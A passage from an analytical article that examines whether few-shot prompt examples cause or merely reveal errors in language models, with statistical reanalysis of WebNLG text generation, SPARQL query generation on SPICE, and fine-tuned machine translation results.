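|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | +25 points |
| 41% | 51% | +10 points |
| 48% | 48% | +7 points |
| 67% | 41% | none |
| 100% | 29% | −12 points |

The first and last rows are the extremes, so with examples, Vicuna's error rate on the inputs it could already handle was between 29% and 66%. The examples may have made the outputs for those inputs substantially better or much worse.

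For LLaMA, the same method gives a range from 0% to 100%, so it doesn't narrow down the error rate among the remaining outputs. Recovered outputs make up 65% of the sample, more than either the inaccurate share (61%) or the accurate share (39%). They could therefore include all of the errors or all of the correct sentences.

Economists use the same reasoning. *Nonparametric Estimation of Truncated Conditional Expectation Functions* (2021) describes how Lee (2009) studied the effect of a job training programme on wages, which are observed only for people with jobs. Some employed trainees would have found work anyway, and others found it only because of the training. Lee bounded the effect by assuming first that those who would have worked anyway were the best-paid of the employed trainees, and then that they were the worst-paid. The method assumes that training never prevents anyone from having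 a job. The equivalent assumption is easier to defend for the WebNLG sample, because the annotators found no off-prompt outputs under the few-shot prompt. If the inputs were the same with and without the examples, the examples can't have made any output off-prompt.

### Sampling error

The changes in the conditional rates are also small enough to be chance. A rough 95% interval for the difference between two error rates *p* and *q*, based on *n* and *m* outputs, is

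(*q* − *p*) ± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*m* )

For Vicuna, *n* includes only the on-prompt zero-shot outputs, about 110 of 150. The published rates fit much better with the 150 outputs per prompt that Klettner describes than with the 75 given in the paper, but the table covers both sample sizes.

| Model | Change in conditional rate (points) | 95% interval with 150 outputs | 95% interval with 75 outputs |
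|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | +1 | −14 to +16 | −21 to +23 |
| Vicuna-7B | +7 | −5 to +19 | −10 to +24 |
| LLaMA-FT-7B | −2 | −11 to +7 | −14 to +10 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −2 | −9 to +5 | −12 to +8 |

Every interval includes zero. If examples had no effect on Vicuna's conditional rate, a difference of seven points or more in either direction would still occur about 26% of the time with 150 outputs per prompt, and over 40% of the time with 75.

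This formula tends to give intervals that are slightly too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that, with 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For single rates, the paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score formula. With Wilson scores, Vicuna's interval still runs from −5 to +19 points. A more serious concern is that the researchers labelled the lowest-scoring outputs instead of a random sample, and no formula for sampling error corrects for that.

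Part of Vicuna's improvement is also uncertain. Its share of accurate outputs rose by 9 points, but with 150 outputs the interval runs from about −2 to +20 points. LLaMA's 25-point gain is well beyond chance at either sample size.

A larger sample could have shown whether the conditional rate rose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 41% to 48%, researchers would need to check roughly 790 on-prompt outputs under each prompt. This is feasible because the WebNLG test set has 1,779 items, though checking them by hand would be tedious. A larger sample still wouldn't show whether the examples or the harder inputs caused any rise.

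### Comparisons with no off-prompt errors

LLaMA-FT and GPT-3.5-Turbo had no off-prompt outputs to recover, so the selection problem doesn't arise. Both became slightly more accurate with examples, and their error rates fell by 2 points on average. If there were 150 outputs per prompt, the interval for that change is −8 to +4 points, so a large harmful effect on these two models is unlikely. This makes it somewhat more credible that examples uncovered Vicuna's inaccuracies rather than causing them. But LLaMA-FT had been fine-tuned on the task and GPT-3.5-Turbo was much larger than Vicuna, so examples might have made only Vicuna less accurate.

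Research on structured output shows that a change of format can cause real harm. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, compared two ways of getting small language models to answer in JSON, a strict data format that other software can read. One was simply to request JSON in the prompt. The other was to block any token that would break a fixed template. Ray ran both on the same problems. These are the results as percentages of all outputs:

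| Result | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Valid format, wrong answer | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Valid format, right answer | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Right answer, whatever the format | 19.7 | 11.0 |

In the first three rows, as in the WebNLG results, nearly all the newly valid outputs were wrong, and the number of usable answers hardly changed. Only the last row shows that enforcement did more than move bad answers into a valid format. The models had more right answers before enforcement, some of them in broken JSON. A similar check would be difficult for WebNLG, because a copied input contains only the original data, not an answer in the wrong format.

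In a second test, Ray asked one model to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid under both methods, so the comparison involved no selection. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Such harm is not inevitable. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that enforcing a format on six models raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy, scored without regard to format, fell only from 57.3% to 55.7%. Both studies changed the rules for picking tokens and kept the examples the same, so their results don't show what happened to Vicuna, but they do show that we can't assume either answer.

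### A paired experiment

Principal stratification has a practical weakness in medicine. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that nobody can identify the patients who would survive under both treatments, and that estimating the effect on them requires assumptions no real experiment could disprove. A patient either receives the drug or doesn't, but researchers can run the same input through a language model under each prompt and see which group the input belongs to.

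To find out whether examples caused errors in Vicuna, researchers could draw a random sample of inputs, run each one with and without examples, and have annotators judge both outputs without knowing which prompt produced them. The results would fall into six groups:

| Output without examples | Accurate with examples | Inaccurate with examples |
|---|---|---|
| On-prompt and accurate | No change | Break |
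| On-prompt but inaccurate | Fix | No change |
| Off-prompt | Recovered, accurate | Recovered, inaccurate |

If examples cause more errors than they correct, breaks will outnumber fixes in the first two rows. The last row contains the errors that examples merely uncover. The table would need another column for a model that sometimes goes off-prompt even with examples.

The terms "fixes" and "breaks" come from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), which uses them to explain McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. In its example, two methods attempt the same 20 problems. The newer method solves eight that the older one got wrong (fixes) and fails on one that the older one got right (a break). The test ignores the 11 problems where both methods had the same result. If neither method were better, a split at least as uneven as eight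 to one would occur only about 4% of the time.

Pairing, which means comparing two sets of scores question by question, usually makes an experiment more precise. Miller explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that pairing removes some of the random variation if the two sets tend to rise and fall together. Running each prompt several times and averaging the results removes more.

Repeated runs also matter because adding almost any text to a prompt may fix some answers and break others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and ran each question 20 times with them and 20 times without. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its success rate on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points, after a correction for random variation between runs.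 On the worst-affected tenth of questions, it fell by almost 20 points. A third prompt, with irrelevant text as long as the examples, would help isolate the effect of the examples themselves.

Related work already includes paired comparisons, such as a paired measure of hallucination in translation. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) raised the limit on output length and tracked what happened to unfinished answers. Two DeepSeek models had run out of space on five of 300 attempts at maths problems. With the higher limit, all five reached an answer, and automatic scoring marked three right and two wrong. Five cases are too few to show whether recovered answers are worse than others, but this is the kind of count the WebNLG study lacks.

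Researchers could also avoid the selection problem by removing off-prompt errors before adding any examples. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), a study of when models settle on an answer, did something similar. To rule out "parsed-subset selection bias", it added a run with templates that made every output readable by the scoring software. For WebNLG, researchers could start with a detailed instruction like the one that stopped GPT-5 mini from going off-prompt, then compare results with and without examples. This would show whether examples make a model less accurate when it already understands the task, but not how they affected Vicuna under the original short instruction.

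### The cost of unnoticed errors

For someone using the model, it may not matter whether examples cause errors or uncover them. A simple rule can catch a copied list of triples before anyone reads it, but a fluent sentence with a wrong date looks like any other sentence. Ray notes that retrying can repair invalid JSON but won't fix a valid answer that is wrong, and a calendar program would accept the 180-minute meeting. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, models translated problems into formal languages for solver software. Of their 1,495 zero-shot failures, 82.3% ran without an error message but were wrong.

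Examples can therefore leave a user worse off even though more of the outputs are right. Suppose a company publishes 100 short texts written by Vicuna, with the error rates from the WebNLG sample. Software catches every off-prompt output, and an employee takes one minute to replace each one. Inaccurate texts are published because nobody notices them, and each one later takes ten minutes to correct and explain to a customer. These times are invented for illustration.

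| | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Off-prompt outputs | 27 × 1 = 27 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Inaccurate outputs | 30 × 10 = 300 minutes | 48 × 10 = 480 minutes |
| Total | 327 minutes | 480 minutes |

With examples, the company publishes nine additional accurate texts written by the model but takes an extra 153 minutes to deal with errors. The examples prevent 27 off-prompt outputs and add 18 inaccurate ones, so they save work only if an inaccurate text takes less than about 1.5 times as long to deal with as an off-prompt one. For LLaMA the threshold is about 1.6. The real thresholds could differ, since the rates come from the models' worst-scoring outputs.

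The company would lose time by using the examples even if they had caused no errors. In that case, 67% of the 27 recovered texts would be inaccurate, and the inaccuracies would take up an average of 6.7 minutes per recovered text. An employee could have written each text in a minute, so the company would do better to leave out the examples and have the employee write all 27.

Checking every text before publication changes the result. If an editor can correct a wrong fact in one minute, the totals become 57 minutes without examples and 48 with them, not counting the time to read 27 more of the model's sentences.

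## Turning questions into database queries

A chatbot has to find facts in a database before it can put them into a sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Semantic Parsing for Conversational Question Answering* (Schneider, Klettner and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models turn a user's question into a database query. Three of the four models were the same as in the WebNLG study. Queries are easier to check than sentences, because a database either runs a query or rejects it. The clearest sign that examples can do harm came from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task. It made no real off-prompt errors without examples, and it became less accurate when they were added.

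### How a query can fail

SPARQL is a language for querying databases made of triples, such as Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. One of Klettner's slides gives the question "Which US administrative territory was Wilford Bacon Hoggatt born in?" and this query:

```
SELECT ?x WHERE {
  wd:Q131993 wdt:P19 ?x .
  ?x wdt:P31 wd:Q852446 .
}
```

The unknown is `?x`. Q131993 is Wikidata's identifier for Hoggatt and P19 means "place of birth", so the first line inside the brackets matches any place where Hoggatt was born. P31 means "is an instance of" and Q852446 stands for US administrative territories, so the next line keeps only places of that kind, and the query returns Indiana.

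If the closing bracket is missing, the database rejects the query with an error message. If Hoggatt and `?x` swap places in the first line, the query runs but looks for things born in Hoggatt and finds nothing. If P20, "place of death", replaces P19, the query can return a real territory, but for the place where Hoggatt died instead of the birthplace.

*TAHOE* (2026), a paper on generating queries in the related language SQL, distinguishes syntax errors, where the database rejects the query, from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. The database reports syntax errors, but finding a semantic error takes a known correct answer or a person who checks. A query with a semantic error is therefore an inaccurate output in the sense used so far. A query with a syntax error does attempt the task, but software can catch it as easily as it catches an off-prompt output.

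### The SPICE experiment

The questions came from SPICE, a dataset of 197,000 conversations about Wikidata facts. *Semantic Parsing for Conversational Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2023) describes how its creators wrote query templates for different kinds of question and filled in the names and relations automatically. Schneider and colleagues tested 1,500 questions of ten types. Some were direct, like the one about Hoggatt. Others, such as "Which genre is associated with it?" and "And which river?", depended on earlier turns of the conversation. The rest included yes-or-no questions, counts and comparisons.

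The prompt gave the relevant Wikidata identifiers with their names, along with up to three earlier turns, so the models didn't have to remember that Q131993 is Hoggatt. It also told them to write only a query, without comments. The few-shot prompt added three examples:

- a yes-or-no question about whether Cirilo Villaverde died in New York City
- a count of the works of art that depict Michael Jordan or pain
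- a question about the national anthem of "that administrative territory", which an earlier turn had identified as Cuba

LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo returned from the WebNLG study. The fourth model, LoRA-7B, was LLaMA-7B after LoRA fine-tuning on 30,000 SPICE conversations.

For the manual check, the researchers drew 15 questions of each type at random and examined every model's output for them under both prompts. This sample avoids two weaknesses of the WebNLG sample, which contained only low-scoring outputs and may have used different inputs for each prompt. One person labelled the outputs and another reviewed the labels. Six of the 150 questions had no reference query, which left 144. The table shows the main error rates in percent, first without examples and then with them.

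| Error | Percentage of | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | LoRA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-prompt | All outputs | 100 → 10 | 13 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| Cut off | On-prompt outputs | – | – | – | 33 → 24 |
| Invalid query | On-prompt outputs that were not cut off | – → 16 | 71 → 26 | 20 → 17 | 1 → 10 |
| Valid query, wrong result | On-prompt outputs without a syntax error | – → 82 | 97 → 86 | 69 → 63 | 12 → 20 |

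An output counts as cut off if it exactly matches the reference query up to the 128-token limit. Klettner separated these outputs from invalid queries because a higher limit would fix them.

The off-prompt rate never falls below 10% because the researchers counted some queries as off-prompt even though they followed the prompt. For 15 of the sampled questions, the expected response in SPICE is to ask the user for clarification, but the prompt didn't mention this option and the models wrote queries as instructed. No model really went off-prompt when it had examples. Without examples, LLaMA never followed the instruction to output only a query, while Vicuna had only about four real off-prompt outputs.

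### More valid queries and more wrong answers

Each row of the table has a different denominator, so it is hard to see what happened to all 144 outputs. The counts below are reconstructed from the rounded percentages, so some may be off by one or two. "Right" covers all outputs that don't fall under the four kinds of failure.

| Outcome | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | LoRA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
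| Off-prompt | 144 → 15 | 19 → 15 | 15 → 15 | 15 → 15 |
| Cut off | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 43 → 31 |
| Invalid query | 0 → 21 | 89 → 33 | 26 → 22 | 1 → 10 |
| Valid query, wrong result | 0 → 89 | 35 → 83 | 71 → 67 | 15 → 24 |
| Right | 0 → 19 | 1 → 13 | 32 → 40 | 70 → 64 |

With examples in the prompt, Vicuna improved on every rate in the published table, but the number of valid queries that returned wrong results more than doubled. Most of its queries had been invalid without examples. Adding examples made many more of them run, which produced about 12 more right answers and 48 more wrong ones that the database could not flag. This is the same counting effect as in the WebNLG results, except that here the error rate among valid queries fell.

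GPT-3.5-Turbo had fewer errors of both kinds. Some of its improvement shows that a wrong result can come from using the wrong form of query. SPARQL has a command, ASK, for yes-or-no questions. Without examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo used SELECT, which returns a list, and got none of these questions right. With three examples in the prompt, one of which used ASK, the model's accuracy on these questions rose to 93%.

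The examples also helped models follow smaller instructions. Without examples, Vicuna filtered results by language in 33% of its on-prompt outputs, although such queries find nothing because the SPICE database has no language labels. With examples, that fell to 6%.

They had little effect on a less common error, the use of identifiers that were not in the prompt. One output contained Q5 where the prompt had given Q502895. Schneider and colleagues interpret this as leaving out part of the identifier, but Q5 is also Wikidata's identifier for "human", so the model may have remembered it from training. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports a clearer case of recall, in which a model supplied the real Wikidata identifier even though the prompt described an imaginary database.

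### Whether examples harmed the fine-tuned model

Only LoRA-7B produced more errors of both kinds relative to the number of outputs that could contain them. The off-prompt outputs were the same 15 clarification questions under both prompts, so the increase can't come from newly attempted inputs, but it could come from outputs changing category.

If LoRA-7B copies a long reference query correctly until it reaches the output limit, the researchers label the output as cut off. If it makes a mistake before the limit when it has examples, they label the output "invalid query", although neither version would have worked. With examples, the judged sample has 18 more invalid or wrong queries but 12 fewer cut-off ones, so this change of label could explain up to two-thirds of the increase. The remaining loss of about six right answers is small enough to be due to chance.

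The automatic scores for all 1,500 questions are more informative. Schneider and colleagues give an F1 score for questions whose answer is a set of entities. F1 combines the share of returned entities that are correct with the share of correct entities that the query returned. They use plain accuracy for yes-or-no questions and counts. "Exact match" is the share of queries identical to the reference. The scores for LoRA-7B without and with examples were:

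| Question type | F1 or accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.867 → 0.963 | 0.970 → 0.917 |
| Reference to an earlier turn | 0.882 → 0.844 | 0.867 → 0.786 |
| Words left out ("And which river?") | 0.855 → 0.618 | 0.754 → 0.526 |
| Logical | 0.900 → 0.810 | 0.926 → 0.779 |
| Yes or no | 0.939 → 0.926 | 0.851 → 0.777 |
| Count | 0.591 → 0.492 | 0.561 → 0.417 |

Cut-off queries can't explain these falls. When the researchers raised the limit to 512 tokens for the zero-shot prompt, the scores in the table barely moved. The higher limit did help with comparisons, which need much longer queries, raising F1 from zero to 0.315. They didn't try the higher limit with examples, so the effect of examples on these long queries is unknown.

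The one apparent gain, LoRA-7B's higher F1 on direct questions, is doubtful. A query identical to the reference should return the same entities, so F1 averaged over questions should be at least as high as the share of exact matches. But LLaMA with examples had an exact-match share of 0.724 on direct questions and an F1 of 0.352. The published F1 probably gives more weight to questions with long lists of answers, and a few of those could have produced LoRA-7B's gain. LoRA-7B had about 24 fewer exact matches on the 460 direct questions, a drop of roughly 2 to 8 percentage points after allowing for chance.

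Exact match can undercount correct queries, because two different queries can return the same result. But the annotators found such alternatives in only 1% of LoRA-7B's outputs, and most of the other scores fell too, so the examples very probably made this model less accurate.

### Why the examples may have caused harm

Schneider and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model had already learned the task, so the examples added unnecessary information that biased its output. Similar declines occur in some fine-tuned translation models and in models fine-tuned to write SQL, the usual language for databases made of tables. *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, after fine-tuning, LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights failed to learn from examples in the prompt. *Open-SQL Framework* (2024) gives scores for two fine-tuned models on BIRD, a benchmark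 of questions about SQL databases. Llama 2 scored 38.0 out of 100 without examples and 30.1 with three examples chosen for their similarity to the question. Code Llama's score fell from 45.8 to 33.6.

Another explanation, from *Open-SQL Framework*, is that fine-tuning had made the models too focused on zero-shot prompts. If so, training data that contains examples should help. *DB-GPT-Hub* (2024) tried this by fine-tuning separate versions of Qwen-7B on prompts with no, one, three or five examples. When the test prompts contained examples, the versions trained with examples did notably better than the version trained without them.

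Like the fine-tuned model in the WebNLG study, LoRA-7B had already been trained on conversations of one to four requests. A prompt with three examples and a new question has four requests, so the layout should have been familiar. Yet examples did the WebNLG model no visible harm.

An unfamiliar layout is therefore a poor explanation for the SPICE results, and the bias hypothesis doesn't explain why only one of the two models suffered. The choice of examples may have mattered, since the researchers used only one set of three. Repeating the test with several sets drawn from the training data would show whether other examples also harm the model.

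### Later results on query generation

Maldonado-Rodríguez, Graciotti and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Querying for Humanities Knowledge Graphs*, compared prompts with no examples, three random examples and the three examples most similar to the question. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model they had not fine-tuned on the task, 477 questions in English and Spanish about a database of fan fiction. Their scoring rules treat a wrong answer differently from an empty one, so one can work out the number of each from the published precision and recall:

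| Result | No examples | Three random examples | Three similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 8 | 142 | 407 |
| Wrong answer | 234 | 239 | 56 |
| Empty result or failed query | 235 | 96 | 14 |

Random examples greatly reduced the number of empty and failed results but barely changed the number of wrong answers. Similar examples reduced both. Among questions that got any answer, the share answered wrongly fell from 97% to 63% with random examples and to 12% with similar ones. For this model, examples that prevented failures did not make its answers less reliable.

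The last column probably makes the model look better than it is. The researchers made the questions by putting different names into 39 templates per language. They excluded examples with the same query as the question, but an example could still come from the same template with a different name, so the model might only have had to replace the name. On paraphrased versions of the questions, 47% of the answers were wrong even with similar examples.

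Some apparent errors also come from the evaluation. Of the 70 failures with similar examples, 12 were correct results that the scoring had rejected, and only 11 were queries that failed to run. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) describes a system that combines examples with database information and a validation step. It traced 11 apparent errors to faulty reference queries. Removing the examples hurt the system more than removing any other component.

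The most common kind of failure depends on the model. In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, Qwen 2.5 32B always wrote an invalid query or broke the required output format. Mistral-Large rarely did either, but its queries often returned the wrong entities. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) found that valid queries with wrong results were the main type of error in current text-to-SQL systems, even after the systems revised their queries.

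Software can repair some invalid queries without any examples. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, ran seven open-weight models on 1,534 BIRD questions with a zero-shot prompt. One provider's service dropped spaces next to digits, turning `LIMIT 1` into `LIMIT1`. Restoring the spaces removed most of an apparent gap of about three points between that service and the same model on rented hardware. Beskorovainyi also sent error messages back to the models and let them try up to twice to correct each failed query. This raised accuracy by only 1.2 to 4.4 points, and even the largest Qwen model had started at just 54.9%. These retries can't catch a query that runs but returns the wrong data, because it produces no error message.

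## Translation with fine-tuned models

The query experiment did not show how often examples turn a good output into a bad one. Some translation research partly answers this by comparing outputs for the same sentence with and without examples. Fine-tuned LLaMA models occasionally translated a sentence well without examples but wrote nonsense with them. Including examples in the fine-tuning data almost stopped this. Base models, however, need examples to avoid off-prompt errors, which in translation usually means writing in the wrong language or continuing after the translation is complete.

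### What examples fix in base models

Bawden and Yvon (2023), in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, tested BLOOM, an open base model with 176 billion weights, trained on text in 46 languages. Their main prompt had the form "French: [sentence] = English:". Without an example, BLOOM often gave the English translation and then added Spanish, German and Italian ones until it reached the length limit. In one case, it translated a passage about tigers correctly, then added in French that tigers can run at over 60 km/h.

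Bawden and Yvon wrote a rule that deleted everything after the first translation and ran language-identification software on what was left. The table shows their results on news text with no examples and with one. BLEU scores in translation research usually run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1.

| Direction | Outputs in the wrong language | BLEU, raw | BLEU, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 189 → 44 of 3,003 | 14.9 → 27.8 | 32.2 → 36.3 |
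| French to English | 49 → 24 of 3,003 | 15.5 → 34.6 | 37.2 → 38.2 |
| English to Hindi | 509 → 76 of 2,507 | 6.8 → 13.6 | 12.1 → 15.7 |
| Hindi to English | 38 → 8 of 2,507 | 12.1 → 25.0 | 24.3 → 25.0 |

For translation into English, nearly all of the benefit of an example came from getting the model to stop after the translation. One example raised the French-to-English score by 19.1 points on raw outputs but by only 1.0 on trimmed outputs, so a simple post-processing rule would have done almost as much. The example was most useful for preventing outputs in the wrong language, which trimming can't fix. When BLOOM was asked to translate into Hindi, about a fifth of its zero-shot outputs were in the wrong language, compared with only 3% with one example.

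It's less clear that the example improved the content. COMET, a score from a model trained on human ratings of translations, depends less on exact wording than BLEU does. After trimming, COMET was lower with the example than without it in three of the four directions. For French to English, for instance, it fell from 0.604 to 0.532. For English to Hindi, it rose from 0.053 to 0.448, largely because over 400 more outputs were in Hindi. BLEU rose in all four directions, so the evidence that the example made the content worse is weak.

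The instruction also affects the output language. When the prompt was "What is the French translation of the sentence", followed by the sentence, about half of the zero-shot outputs were not in French. The Hindi version of this prompt produced only 10 outputs in Hindi.

Prompted translations can also contain the kinds of factual error that Schneider and colleagues found in text generated from database facts. Zhang, Haddow and Birch (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation*, studied GLM-130B, a base model trained on Chinese and English. With one example in the prompt, it translated a Chinese report about Tibetan antelopes but left the name of the park's management office in Chinese. It also changed 2019 to 2109 and, in one place, 2018 to 2808. They list copied phrases, mistranslated names and dates, and invented content among the model's problems. They don't count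 these errors or show what the model wrote for the same sentence without an example, so their paper doesn't show whether examples cause them.

On average, examples improved GLM-130B's translations considerably. Its COMET score on Wikipedia text rose from 33.9 with no examples to 48.3 with one random example and 51.1 with five (COMET scores can be negative). But the choice of example mattered. In a smaller test that tried many different examples, a single example often gave worse results than none. Examples that paired a sentence with an unrelated "translation" almost always made the translations worse.

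In Bawden and Yvon's study, the multilingual instruction-tuned model mT0 behaved differently from BLOOM. Its output rarely needed trimming, and adding one example to the prompt lowered its BLEU score in all ten combinations of dataset and translation direction that they tried. For Hindi-to-English news, the score fell from 26.1 to 20.1.

### LLaMA models trained to translate

Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) examined this effect in much more detail in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning*. They used LLaMA-7B, which was also the base model in the WebNLG study, and the larger LLaMA-13B. The models translated between English and Dutch, French, German, Portuguese and Russian in both directions. For each of these ten language pairs, they collected 250,000 training sentences with translations.

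The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune two versions of each model. For the plain version, every training prompt was zero-shot and consisted of an instruction to translate the source text from one language to the other, followed by the sentence. For the mixed version, they put zero to five examples from a separate pool before the instruction. They chose the number at random for each training item, so about one prompt in six had no examples.

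Each model then translated the test sentences once without examples and once with five. For each sentence, the researchers drew the five examples at random from data of the same kind. They tested the models on general text, medical and legal documents, COVID-19 material from the TICO dataset, and customer-service chats.

Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B improved its translations about as much as putting examples in the base model's prompt. On Flores, a general test set, the base model's COMET score for English to Russian was 57.6 out of 100 without examples and 83.4 with five. The plain fine-tuned version scored 84.7 without any. It also stopped at the end of the translation, so its outputs needed no trimming. LoRA trained about 134 million weights, a fiftieth as many as full fine-tuning, and did about as well. Fine-tuning on only 2,000 examples was enough to beat the base model with five examples in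 its prompt.

Adding examples to the fine-tuned models' prompts had a small effect on average. The figures below are the changes in COMET from adding five examples, averaged over the language pairs in each test set.

| Test set | 7B, plain | 7B, mixed | 13B, plain | 13B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (Flores) | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medical | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Law | −1.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
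| COVID-19 (TICO) | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Chat | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The plain 7B model got worse on every test set, and most on legal text. This was surprising because examples should be most useful for specialised text, where they can show the right terms and style. The effect on the plain 13B model was much smaller and not always negative. Alves and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to use examples, a conclusion the 7B results support better than the 13B results.

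### Good translations that collapsed

An average drop this small could mean that every translation became slightly worse or that a few became useless. Alves and colleagues compared each sentence's scores with and without examples and found that most differences were close to zero, but a few were extreme in both directions. They read some of the extreme cases and found translations that were correct without examples but contained hallucinated content when examples were added.

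To count these cases, they looked for sentences whose translation scored above 30 BLEU without examples and below 3 with them. An output that scores above 30 usually shares a good many phrases with the human translation, while one below 3 shares almost nothing. They adapted this measure from earlier work in which researchers made small changes to the source sentence and checked whether the translation fell apart. Here the sentence stayed the same and the change was the added examples. These are the percentages that met the test, in order of the plain 7B model's rate:

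| Test set | 7B, plain | 7B, mixed | 13B, plain | 13B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2.70 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Chat | 1.80 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Medical | 1.09 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| COVID-19 (TICO) | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| General (Flores) | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Adding examples to the prompt ruined about one in 37 of the plain 7B model's legal translations. The model had translated each of these sentences reasonably well without examples, so the failures can't be explained by inputs it attempted only when given examples, as they might be in the WebNLG results.

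However, the measure counts only losses. Gains from below 3 BLEU to above 30 would be just as relevant, and Alves and colleagues found some but give no rate for them. For example, when asked to translate "May I take your order number please?" into German, the plain 7B model repeated the English sentence, but with examples in the prompt it wrote a German one. The collapse rates therefore show that examples can do serious damage, but not whether they did more harm than good overall.

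The thresholds also can't detect the kind of error that worried Schneider and colleagues, because a translation with one wrong dose or date would still score far above 3 BLEU. They rule out a collapse whenever the zero-shot translation scored below 30, however bad the few-shot one is. This probably excluded many sentences, since the plain 7B model's overall BLEU score for English-to-German legal text was only 26. If the percentages are shares of all test sentences, as seems likely, the real rate of collapse could be considerably higher.

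The outputs failed in several ways:

- Some had nothing to do with the source. A sentence about racist abuse of Asian people in Britain and the United States became a Portuguese sentence about longer school holidays in Turkmenistan.
- Some repeated themselves. One French translation consisted of the character "Â" over and over. The zero-shot translation of the same sentence had begun with a single stray "Â" but was otherwise readable.
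- Some were in the wrong language.
- Some copied text from the prompt, either the source sentence or one of the examples. Alves and colleagues describe this as common in the plain models.

Translation researchers call the first kind a detached hallucination. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) treats it as the most severe case, in which the output is completely detached from the source. Copied text and wrong-language outputs would be off-prompt errors under the definitions used for WebNLG, but translation researchers often call them hallucinations too. For example, *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) includes a Lithuanian output that restates the request to translate and then quotes the English sentence. Some of the plain models' errors were therefore off-prompt errors, which examples are supposed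 to prevent.

A rough calculation suggests these few collapses could account for most of the average loss. Suppose each one lowers a sentence's score by 50 COMET points, a round number chosen for illustration. For the plain 7B model on legal text, collapses in 2.70% of sentences would then lower the average by 1.35 points, and the actual fall was about 1.5. For medical text, the calculation gives 0.55 points, against an actual fall of about 0.5. For chat, it gives 0.9, far more than the actual 0.3, so if the assumption is about right, the examples must have improved some other chat translations. Most users of the plain 7B model would have noticed no difference on most sentences, but would occasionally have got a useless translation.

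### Putting examples into the training data

The mixed 7B model had far fewer collapses on every test set, and it no longer copied text from the prompt. The collapse rate for legal text fell from 2.70% to 0.05%. Mixing doesn't seem to hurt translation when the prompt has no examples, since the mixed model's zero-shot COMET scores were usually slightly higher than the plain model's (81.6 versus 80.8 for English-to-German legal text). Alves and colleagues also got nearly the same results when half of the training prompts had no examples, so the exact proportion doesn't seem to matter much.

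One simple explanation is that the plain model wasn't trained on prompts with this layout. Its training prompts all opened with the instruction to translate, while the few-shot prompts opened with a line announcing several translations, followed by numbered examples. An unfamiliar layout is a more plausible cause here than it was for the SPICE query model. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but one could fine-tune a model on prompts with the new layout and irrelevant contents, then see whether the collapses disappear.

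The mixed model could use examples when they were relevant. In one legal sentence, it left the German abbreviation GVO unchanged when translating zero-shot, but correctly wrote "GMOs" (genetically modified organisms) when given examples. Another example helped it put the words of a regulation's title in the usual order. But the average gains from examples were tiny, at most 0.3 points for the 7B model. Mixed training mainly made it safe to include examples, but random ones weren't very useful.

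In *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) found a related loss when they compared few-shot translation by LLaMA and Falcon models, with 7 to 65 billion weights, before and after fine-tuning on sentence pairs. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B followed the informal style of five examples in 98.2% of cases when translating into German. After training on only 18,000 sentence pairs, it did so in 86.2%, even though its general translation scores were still improving. Its few-shot COMET score for English-to-Russian texts about COVID-19 also fell slightly, from 0.831 to 0.823.

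These figures show that fine-tuning made examples less effective, but not that the fine-tuned models would have done better without examples, because Stap and colleagues didn't compare few-shot and zero-shot prompts on these tasks. They regard mixed training as a partial remedy that needs data for each ability one wants to keep. They instead added ordinary single-language documents to the training data, using as many documents as sentence pairs. This generally preserved more of the abilities that were otherwise lost. LLaMA-7B's average zero-shot COMET score was also higher with this mix (0.818) than after training on the same total number of sentence pairs (0.815).

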